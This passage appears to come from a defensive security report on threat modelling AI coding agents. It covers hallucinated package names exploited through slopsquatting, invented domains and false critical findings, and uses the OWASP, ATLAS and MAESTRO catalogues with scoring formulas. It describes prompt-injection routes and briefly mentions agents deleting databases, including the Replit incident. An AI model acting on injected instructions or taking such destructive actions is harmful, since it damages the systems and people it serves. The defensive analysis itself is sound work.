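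A newer entry, CWE-1434, comes closer to covering false output directly. It describes a product in which a model's settings, such as temperature, lead to an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected output. A team would introduce this weakness without an attacker's help if it set a high temperature to make its chatbot friendlier and the chatbot invented more refund rules as a result.

The CVE Program, which assigns the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, counts an instance of one or more weaknesses in this sense as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it, with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The missing check in a refund system fits this definition if a dishonest customer could exploit it, even if none has. An occasional wrong answer that nobody can use for anything is much harder to fit.

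OWASP takes the broadest view of what counts as a security failure. Its 2025 entry calls misinformation "a core vulnerability" and describes the harm from an inaccurate medical chatbot, one of its examples, as a breakdown of both safety and security. Help Net Security reports that the project leads call misinformation "a system-level failure" in the 2026 edition, because software now uses model output to authorise actions, generate code and coordinate agents. Even so, they list security incidents as only one of several possible results, including financial loss, safety risks and disruption.

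OWASP has applied the same wide approach to another risk, Unbounded Consumption. This risk mainly concerns attackers who run up a company's costs, but Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security points out in ReversingLabs that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust the same budget. A spending limit can stop both, and few people would object to a security team setting one. This makes it harder to argue that a security list should ignore accidents.

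### The case for treating it as quality or safety

A common objection to counting hallucinations as security failures when nobody attacks is that security deals with opponents, who can exploit an error deliberately. Suppose a shop's refund agent wrongly approves one in 1,000 ineligible claims. With 10,000 such claims a month at $100 each, the shop loses about $1,000 a month, which it may accept as a cost of doing business. But a fraudster who discovers the wording that triggers the error can repeat it until somebody stops him, so a security analyst has to consider the worst case rather than the average that a quality engineer can work with.

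This is a good reason to assess accidents and attacks separately, but a weaker reason to assign them to teams that don't communicate. The shop can't predict which accidental errors a fraudster will discover. Each accidental refund shows that the system will pay an ineligible claim, and the security team would want to know that before a fraudster finds out.

A second objection is that the word "vulnerability" would become useless if it covered every false statement. A security team that had to log factual errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong capital of Australia, would have less time for stolen passwords. The curl project's team, for example, lost time to reports that did not describe real security problems.

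Those who favour the wider view can answer by looking at consequences rather than truth. OWASP's 2026 definition excludes some trivial errors but still includes too many, because almost any credible wrong answer could influence some decision. A stricter test would count an output only if it caused the system to do something its owner's rules forbid. Under that test, an unauthorised refund would be a security failure, but a wrong answer about Australia's capital would not.

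Others object that hallucination is a limit of the model rather than a flaw in an application. Unlike a faulty line of code, it cannot be fully fixed with a patch. In a critique of OWASP's list, felipepenha writes that the list often blurs this distinction, and that overreliance is more a risk of user behaviour than a technical exploit.

Prompt injection is also hard to fix completely. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo tells ReversingLabs that instructions and data reach a model through the same channel, so each defence makes an attack less likely without ruling it out. Practitioners still voted prompt injection the top security risk, so the lack of a complete fix can't disqualify hallucination as a security failure. CWE-1426 also describes a missing check, which the company can fix.

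The argument that the harm depends on user behaviour is somewhat persuasive when the user is an expert. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases, and the court expected them to. The argument is much weaker when the company supplied the answer itself, as Air Canada did, or when a program acts on the output before anyone reads it. Phishing also depends on user behaviour, and security teams don't exclude it for that reason.

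### The case for treating it as security

The main argument on the other side is that false output damages the integrity of information. US federal law defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Under that definition, whether false output damages integrity depends on what it changes. The shop's chatbot doesn't change the written policy when it tells a customer that she has 30 days, but an agent that saves the 30-day rule in a shared memory or publishes it on the help page has changed the company's records.

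Those who treat hallucination as a quality problem could reply that an agent with permission to edit the help page has made an authorised but wrong change, like an employee who mistypes a price. Security controls don't normally prevent an authorised person from making a mistake. But "improper" can mean more than "unauthorised". Companies already require a second person to approve large payments in case the first is dishonest or mistaken, and an auditor would want that control whichever was more likely.

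By this standard the three harms differ. The Air Canada decision doesn't mention the chatbot altering any record. An invented citation does enter a court's files, but the lawyer was entitled to file documents, so calling it a loss of integrity seems strained. False reports to curl resemble a loss of availability, because they take up the time of the people who would handle real reports. A deliberate flood of requests would have a similar effect, although the reporters may only have wanted the reward.

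A stronger argument for counting hallucinations as security failures is that they can lead to harmful actions. A false statement can lead an agent to delete a database, disconnect a computer or pay the wrong person, and the damage may be the same as in an attack. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Steve Wilson says security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. His wording covers both a model's own mistakes and those an attacker causes.

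Someone who thinks of hallucination as a quality problem can accept all of this and still object to calling it a security failure. On this view, if an agent deletes a live database because it invented a maintenance task, the hallucination triggers the deletion, but the vulnerability is the agent's excessive permission to delete the database. OWASP covers that permission separately, under Excessive Agency.

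This describes the deletion better, and it is more practical because a company can remove the permission today, while it can only reduce the number of hallucinations. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, makes much the same point in ReversingLabs about deception. He says nobody can guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but permissions can be strict even when the model's behaviour is uncertain.

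Limiting permissions doesn't solve every case, however. The refund agent needs permission to pay refunds, and it uses that permission for its intended purpose even when it pays the wrong customer. A limit on the size of each payment would reduce the loss, but only a check on the claim itself would catch the error. The security of such systems depends partly on whether the output is true, because what the agent outputs about the policy determines who gets the money.

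Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that more checks will solve the problem. He argues in ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew each time it runs. He would rather build systems that detect failures quickly, trace their cause and adapt. He expects security for agents to become more like site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.

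His proposal works well for errors that the company can reverse. The shop could find and correct its 30-day rule after a few small losses. The proposal works badly when the first error causes damage that can't be undone, as with a deleted database that has no backup or a patient who takes a dangerous combination of drugs. It also weakens the division between quality and security, since a reliability team would notice a run of wrong refunds before anyone knew whether a fraudster had caused them.

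The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call the problem than about what to do. An unprovoked false answer is best treated as a quality or safety problem while it is only an answer, even when it is expensive, as it was for Air Canada. It becomes a security problem when it causes a system to change a record, use a permission or spend money in a way that the system owner's rules forbid. By that test, the people who run the chatbot should handle the shop's 30-day answer, and the security team should help them handle the refund that the agent pays because of it.

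## How does a security team build a threat analysis from these catalogues?

A security team builds a threat model by answering four questions about one system: what it does, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether that was enough. OWASP takes these questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by security practitioners. The catalogues help mostly with what can go wrong. ATLAS, for example, describes attackers registering names that models invent, but the team has to find out whether its own agent can install a package without human approval.

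Suppose the clothing shop's developers start using a coding agent. The agent recommends and installs Python packages, opens web addresses to read documentation, and writes tickets about flaws it finds in the shop's code.

### What does the system do?

Security teams usually draw a system's data flows as a diagram, but a list can hold the same information.

1. A developer types a request. The agent's software adds files from the project and the agent's saved notes, and sends everything to a model that another company runs.
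2. The model returns text, and the software looks in it for commands to carry out.
3. If the text contains an installation command, the software runs it. The installer fetches the package from PyPI, and the package's code can then run on the developer's machine.
4. If the text contains a web address, the software opens it and sends the page's text back to the model.
5. If the text reports a flaw, the software files a ticket. When a ticket is marked critical, an older program switches off the affected part of the shop's website until an engineer has looked at it.

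Model output becomes an action in steps 3, 4 and 5. The switch-off in step 5 is the easiest to miss, because the shop wrote that rule when only employees filed tickets. Step 4 also gives the model text from a stranger's web page, so a bad page could lead to a bad installation later.

The list should cover repairs as well as new requests. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Park describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research for a small web application. When the code failed to run, the agent suggested installing starlette-reverse-proxy, a package that did not exist on PyPI. A developer with broken code may be less inclined to question a suggested fix.

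### What can go wrong?

At each of the three steps, the team asks what would happen if the output were false, both when nobody exploits the error and when an attacker has prepared for it. This gives at least three threat entries.

| | Invented package | Invented domain | False finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model invents a package name | The model invents an address for the payment company's test site | The model reports a serious flaw that the code doesn't have |
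| Attacker | Whoever registered the package name | Whoever registered the domain | None |
| Asset | Passwords and source code on the developer's machine | The shop's access key for the payment company | The saved-card feature at checkout |
| Harm | Theft, and possibly further intrusion | Fraud with the stolen key, or hostile instructions that the agent follows | Lost sales and wasted engineering time |
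| ATLAS identifiers | AML.T0062, AML.T0060, AML.T0010.001 | AML.T0062, AML.T0060 | None |
| OWASP identifiers | LLM07:2026, T17, ASI04 | LLM07:2026, and T6 if the page contains instructions | LLM07:2026, and T5 or ASI08 if the error spreads |
| Control | Install only approved packages, in an isolated environment without passwords | Open only listed addresses, and keep the key where the agent can't read it | Reproduce the flaw before switching anything off |
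| Test | Ask for a harmless package that exists but isn't approved | Ask for a page on an unlisted domain that the shop owns | File made-up findings marked critical |
| Owner | Head of developer tools | Head of payments | Engineer in charge of checkout |

In OWASP's threat T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, an attacker redirects an agent, for example through text the agent reads. The false finding has no ATLAS identifier because ATLAS describes what attackers do. A team that started with ATLAS and looked for matches in its own system would probably never write an entry for the false finding. CWE-1426, insufficient checking of AI output, fits all three.

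Identifiers make it easier to find advice and compare incidents, but people make mistakes when they copy them. MITRE's own entry on guardrails links to the entry on logging as AML.M0021, which is the number for written guidelines for models. The correct number for logging is AML.M0024. The team should therefore record each category's name, number and edition.

Each entry has one owner, so the shop knows whom to call if a test fails. Other people may also contribute. OWASP's guide to scoring agent risks describes several roles, including a security lead who runs the assessment, developers who explain how the agent works, and business owners who decide how much risk is acceptable.

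### STRIDE and the missing attacker

Microsoft created the STRIDE checklist in the late 1990s. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team goes through its data flows and asks how an attacker could cause each of the six.

The squatting cases suit this method. The malicious package is disguised as a useful library (spoofing), can change the project's code (tampering) and copies passwords (information disclosure). It also runs with the developer's access, which its publisher never had (elevation of privilege). The invented domain is spoofing if the attacker's page imitates the payment company's.

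Spoofing describes a slopsquatted package less exactly, because the package may be the only one that has ever had its name. A typosquatter imitates a particular package, so a developer can compare the two publishers, but a slopsquatted package may have no genuine counterpart to compare it with.

The false finding fits STRIDE poorly. "Denial of service" describes the result, because a feature goes offline, and a wrong ticket looks a little like tampering. But for these categories, the team would normally ask who could flood the checkout page or alter a ticket without permission. It could add traffic limits and strong passwords without considering that the agent might file a false ticket from its own, fully authorized account.

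OWASP says that methods such as STRIDE grew out of traditional software vulnerabilities, and that teams must extend them or map them to AI. For this system, it would help a lot to also ask, at each action, what happens if the output is false and nobody has attacked.

Repudiation concerns actions that nobody can trace afterwards. If the shop keeps no record of what the model read, an engineer can't tell whether the model invented a flaw or repeated one from a web page. MITRE recommends logging an agent's inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and installation commands. Such a log would also help after a package theft, when investigators need to know who or what first suggested the package name.

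### What OWASP's decision path and MAESTRO add

OWASP's decision path asks six yes-or-no questions and lists the threats that follow from each yes.

| Question about the agent | Shop's answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | Yes | T6, T7, T8 |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Yes, its saved notes | T1, T5 |
| Does it act through tools? | Yes | T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 |
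| Does the system rely on authentication? | Yes | T9 |
| Does it need people to work properly? | Yes, for some approvals | T10, T15 |
| Does it work with other agents? | No | None |

The shop's answers select 14 of the 17 threats, so the path does little to shorten the list. It's more useful for finding threats the team might have missed. For example, a team that planned to rely on human approvals might not have thought of T10, which covers attackers who flood reviewers with requests.

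For the invented package, the path leads to T17, Supply Chain Compromise. OWASP's two examples of T17 are the Replit deletion and an attack on Amazon's Q coding agent, in which someone put a destructive prompt into the agent's code repository and Amazon unknowingly published it. Neither began with a package name invented by a model, so the team would still need ATLAS to understand how the attacker chooses a name. The question about memory leads the team to T5 for the false finding.

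MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, which OWASP lists in its scoring guide. At each layer, the team could ask one question about the invented package.

| Layer | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | How often does this model invent package names? |
| Data operations | Does the agent read current package documentation? |
| Agent frameworks | Does the software pass names straight to the installer? |
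| Deployment infrastructure | What can the installed code reach? |
| Evaluation and observability | Does the log show where each name came from? |
| Security and compliance | Who may approve a new package? |
| Agent ecosystem | Who can publish a package under that name? |

The layers show the team several places where it could stop the same attack, and different people may be responsible for each. STRIDE and the decision path mostly help the team think of threats. MAESTRO also makes it harder to forget a component, such as a log that nobody owns.

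OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but does not follow it in its own threat catalogue. OWASP explains that formal methods can put off newcomers and that MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine learning threats, which the catalogue leaves out. A small team like the shop's could reasonably start with the list of data flows and the extra question about accidents, then use MAESTRO's seven layers to look for gaps.

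### How often could it happen?

The team can make a rough estimate of how often the agent will install a malicious package under an invented name:

malicious installs = N × h × r × (1 − c).

Here N is the number of packages the agent tries to install in a month, h is the share of those packages whose names the model invented, r is the share of invented packages whose names an attacker holds, and c is the share of those attacker-held packages that the shop's controls block.

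With hypothetical values of 10,000 for N, 0.01 for h, 0.001 for r and 0.9 for c, the agent suggests 100 hallucinated packages a month. On average, 0.1 of these leads to an attacker, and the controls stop 90% of those, leaving 0.01 malicious installs a month, or about one every eight years.

| Situation | N | h | r | c | Malicious installs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
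| Higher rate of invention | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Controls miss every registered name | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Attacker holds one name that the model often repeats | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 |

The higher rate of invention is close to what Churilov measured in recent models, and it matters much less than r. Suppose the month's 100 invented suggestions contain 81 different names, of which 80 appear once and one appears 20 times. An attacker who registers only the repeated name holds about 1% of the names but receives 20% of the suggestions. To estimate r, the team should therefore count suggestions rather than distinct names. Attackers have good reason to register the names that models repeat, so r will tend to be higher than a count of registered names suggests.

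The team can't look r up, but it can roughly estimate it from its own logs. It could list the names its agent has invented, check weekly whether any now has a package, and inspect any packages it finds. In Churilov's data, one of 2,282 invented names had a package that a public database listed as malicious. That would put r at about 0.0004 if the names were all equally common, which they were not.

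An average of 0.01 a month can also mislead, because malicious installs would probably come in clusters. For example, r may be zero for years, until an attacker registers a name that the agent often repeats and several developers install the package in the same week.

The same calculation works for false findings, but without r, because no attacker is needed. If the agent files 200 critical findings a month, 5% are false and the team catches 90% of those, the shop will wrongly switch off a feature about once a month. With these numbers, the accident happens 100 times as often as the theft. A single theft could still do far more damage, so the team also needs to estimate the damage from each.

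### What does an AIVSS score measure?

OWASP also offers a scoring method for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 begins with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 measure of how severe a software flaw is, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × t] × m.

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The value of t depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. It is normally 0.97, the value for a flaw with a demonstrated exploit. The value of m is 1 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

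One of OWASP's worked examples is similar to the shop's invented package. An agent loads a compromised library, whose code takes over the machine. B is 9.3 and F is 6.5, so the score with weak protection is 9.3 + 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 9.7 after rounding. OWASP rates scores of 9.0 or higher as critical.

The AIVSS score would be the same whether the agent installed ten packages a month or 10,000, because its formula has no terms for N, h or r. The team needs both measures, since AIVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in a particular kind of agent and the exposure formula estimates how often one kind of failure will happen.

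Some useful changes also barely affect the AIVSS score. Suppose the shop makes a person approve every installation, which lowers the autonomy factor from 1 to 0. If the other values stay the same, the score falls by less than 0.07 and still rounds to 9.7, because the base score is so high that the agent's abilities can hardly raise it. To get a noticeably lower score, the shop would have to record the approval step as a protection instead, which would lower the score to 8.1 if it counted as a partial protection.

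When B is low, the agent's abilities matter much more. In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goals, and B is 2.1 while the final score is 7.1. OWASP recommends restricting the agent in such cases, since fixing the underlying flaw would change little. The score is probably most useful to the shop for deciding whether to change the software or limit the agent.

The protection values are much coarser than c. A control that blocks 99% of malicious packages cuts exposure by 99%, but it can lower an AIVSS score by at most a third. OWASP set this limit because it believes no protection can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, and it calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional. As a result, no finding with strong protection can score above 6.7, so all of them count as medium or low. A team could therefore move its worst problem out of the top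 two bands by overstating its protection. OWASP tries to prevent this by assuming weak protection until the assessor demonstrates stronger protection.

OWASP warns against averaging scores, or treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4. The scores rank findings, but equal differences in score don't mean equal differences in harm. The team can, however, add up expected numbers of installs across projects or compare them from month to month, as long as it remembers that the inputs are guesses.

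The false finding is hard to score with CVSS because there is no attack, and CVSS rates how an attacker would reach the system, how difficult the attack is and what access it requires. OWASP does score one flaw that needs no attacker, a programming mistake that leaves gaps in an agent's logs, by rating what an ordinary user could trigger. The shop could score the false finding the same way, but it would learn more by counting false findings.

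### What will the team do about it?

The available controls interrupt the path from error to harm at different steps, and the evidence for them varies.

| Control | What it interrupts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in retrieved sources | The model's false output | Measured, with many errors remaining |
| Existence check | Acceptance of a name that nobody has registered | Fails by design once someone registers it |
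| Age check | Acceptance of a newly registered name | Reasoning from how the attack works |
| Approved list | Acceptance of any unfamiliar name | Reasoning from how the attack works |
| Human approval | The action | Recommended by OWASP and MITRE, with known weaknesses |
| Isolation | The harm after installation | Recommended by Park and MITRE, but Park did not test it |

Grounding has the most direct evidence. Retrieval more than halved the share of invented packages in the test of eight models described earlier, and Cursor found the right repository far more often when it searched first. In a small comparison, Park gave 11 models 100 web programming tasks, then manually ran the ten tasks with the most invented packages in three complete coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many package names as the models alone. Cursor, which had live web search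 and up-to-date documentation, invented the fewest.

Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, and these were unusual. A model wrote them, with instructions to require the latest libraries, and some of the libraries it asked for did not exist. In three of the five tasks Park prints in full, every missing package the agent named was already in the task. One asked for message search built with "GraphitORM" and "Morpher", and Cursor listed graphitorm and morpher. These cases measure whether an agent rejects a false request, which is important but different from whether it invents names itself.

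Live search also introduced an error. For another task, Cursor found serverless-python-requirements, a JavaScript package on npm, and listed it as a Python package. An attacker could register the same name on PyPI.

An existence check is the most obvious control and the weakest, because an invented name passes as soon as an attacker registers it. The check still has a high success rate, because nearly all invented names are unregistered and it rejects those correctly. That rate is the wrong value for c, which concerns only the names that attackers hold.

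Park gives the same warning about looking up names on PyPI. His example of a real attack, a malicious package called ccxt-mexc-futures, is less convincing because he doesn't show that a model invented the name. He also recommends telling agents to check that a package exists before they finish their code, which would mainly save developers from broken programs.

The shop's software can also record every package name that didn't exist when the agent first suggested it, and block that name if a package later appears under it. The developer would then see a warning when an ordinary existence check would pass. This wouldn't help with names that an attacker registered before the agent first suggested them.

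An age check refuses packages published in, say, the past 90 days. The delay gives registries and security companies time to find malicious code. It would have blocked nearly all the huggingface-cli downloads that the researchers counted, since these came within about three months. But a patient attacker can register a name and wait. An attacker can also publish a harmless package and add malicious code a year later, so the check should apply to each new version as well as to the package.

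With an approved list, the agent may install the packages on the list, and somebody has to vet anything else. The list fails if its maintainer adds names after a quick look at PyPI, because that only repeats the existence check by hand. It also can't protect the shop when an approved package becomes malicious. Park mentions that attackers put a back door in rand-user-agent, a JavaScript package with more than 45,000 weekly downloads.

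Isolation limits the damage from both kinds of package. The agent installs and runs code in a temporary environment that contains no passwords and can connect only to approved addresses. MITRE recommends building that environment from a clean copy before each run, so that no malicious code carries over. The protection ends when someone moves the finished project to a developer's machine or the live website, because the malicious package moves with it. The shop therefore also needs the approved list.

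Approving 10,000 installations a month by hand, at one minute each, would take a reviewer more than eight hours every working day, and the reviewer would probably soon stop reading the requests. OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals and having people review the rest, and MITRE likewise suggests matching the amount of oversight to the consequences. In the shop, a person could review only packages that aren't on the list, perhaps 50 a month.

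OWASP also suggests giving reviewers short AI-written explanations so that they can decide faster. This could do harm with the false finding, because the explanation may come from the same model that hallucinated the flaw, and a clear summary of a nonexistent flaw is more persuasive than a confusing one. The engineer should see the relevant lines of code and the result of an attempt to trigger the flaw.

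As the main control for false findings, a separate program or an engineer tries to reproduce the flaw before the older program may switch anything off. MITRE recommends doing this validation outside the agent. The drawback is that a real flaw stays open during the test. Some real flaws are also hard to reproduce, so the shop might let an engineer override the rule.

To guard against the invented domain, the shop can allow the agent to reach only the addresses in its contracts with the payment company. Blocking all other addresses would make the agent much less useful for reading documentation, so the shop could instead let it read other pages in an environment that holds no keys and can't install anything.

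### Was it enough?

The team tests the controls under the conditions in which they have to work. To test the approved list, it can publish a harmless package on a private registry and ask the agent to use it. The package must exist, because a missing one would fail to install even if the shop had no controls.

The number of tests matters too. If the controls blocked only 90% of such packages, they would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of blocking all 30. Thirty clean results are therefore fairly good evidence that c is at least 0.9, though only for packages like those tested. Ten clean results would be much weaker evidence, because controls that block 90% would block all ten about a third of the time.

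To test the false finding threat, the team can file fake critical tickets in a copy of the system and count how many cause something to be switched off. The test should also include tickets for real flaws, because a control that rejected every ticket would pass a test that used only fake ones.

OWASP recommends a new assessment when a team adds an agent, tool, model or memory, when new attacks appear, and at regular intervals. It also warns that components can together create risks that none of them has alone. For example, the shop's ticket rule was harmless while people wrote the tickets, and the agent could do little damage until its tickets reached that rule. Teams should also retest after updates, since a few months of changes to Cursor's command-line tool greatly affected how often it invented a repository's owner.

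For larger organisations, OWASP proposes a governance board that decides which kinds of agent the company may use, and a separate committee that rates each one as high, moderate or low risk. Two committees would be excessive for the shop, which could get most of the benefit by requiring the three owners to agree before the agent receives a new permission.

### Do real teams work this way?

There is some evidence that threat modelling helps in practice. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught a structured method, adapted from military planning, to 25 employees of New York City's cyber defence agency. Thirty days later, 20 were using it regularly at work. After 120 days, the protections they had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts.

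These results are unusually concrete, but the study followed a single organisation, and some of the benefit may have come from giving staff time to think about security. The method also differed from using a threat catalogue, because employees worked out what their organisation most needed to protect. That is closer to asking what the system does than to looking up what can go wrong.

STRIDE has been tested more directly. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply it to a software system. Most of the threats the students listed were valid, but the students missed many others. Experienced engineers might do better, but the result is still a reason to have a second person go through the data flows and not to assume that a completed checklist covers every threat.

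Both studies predate today's coding agents, so they provide little evidence on whether the newer catalogues help a team catch false findings or invented names. OWASP says that teams commonly use MAESTRO to look for risks before scoring them, but gives no figures. It also cites an analysis by Huang and Habler (2025) that applies MAESTRO to Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents. The Cloud Security Alliance published both MAESTRO and this analysis, which shows how the method works but not whether independent teams benefit from it.

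To test the catalogues fairly, researchers could give several teams the same description of a coding agent and let only half of the teams use the catalogues. They could then compare how long each group took and how many threats it found from a prepared list, including some threats with no attacker.
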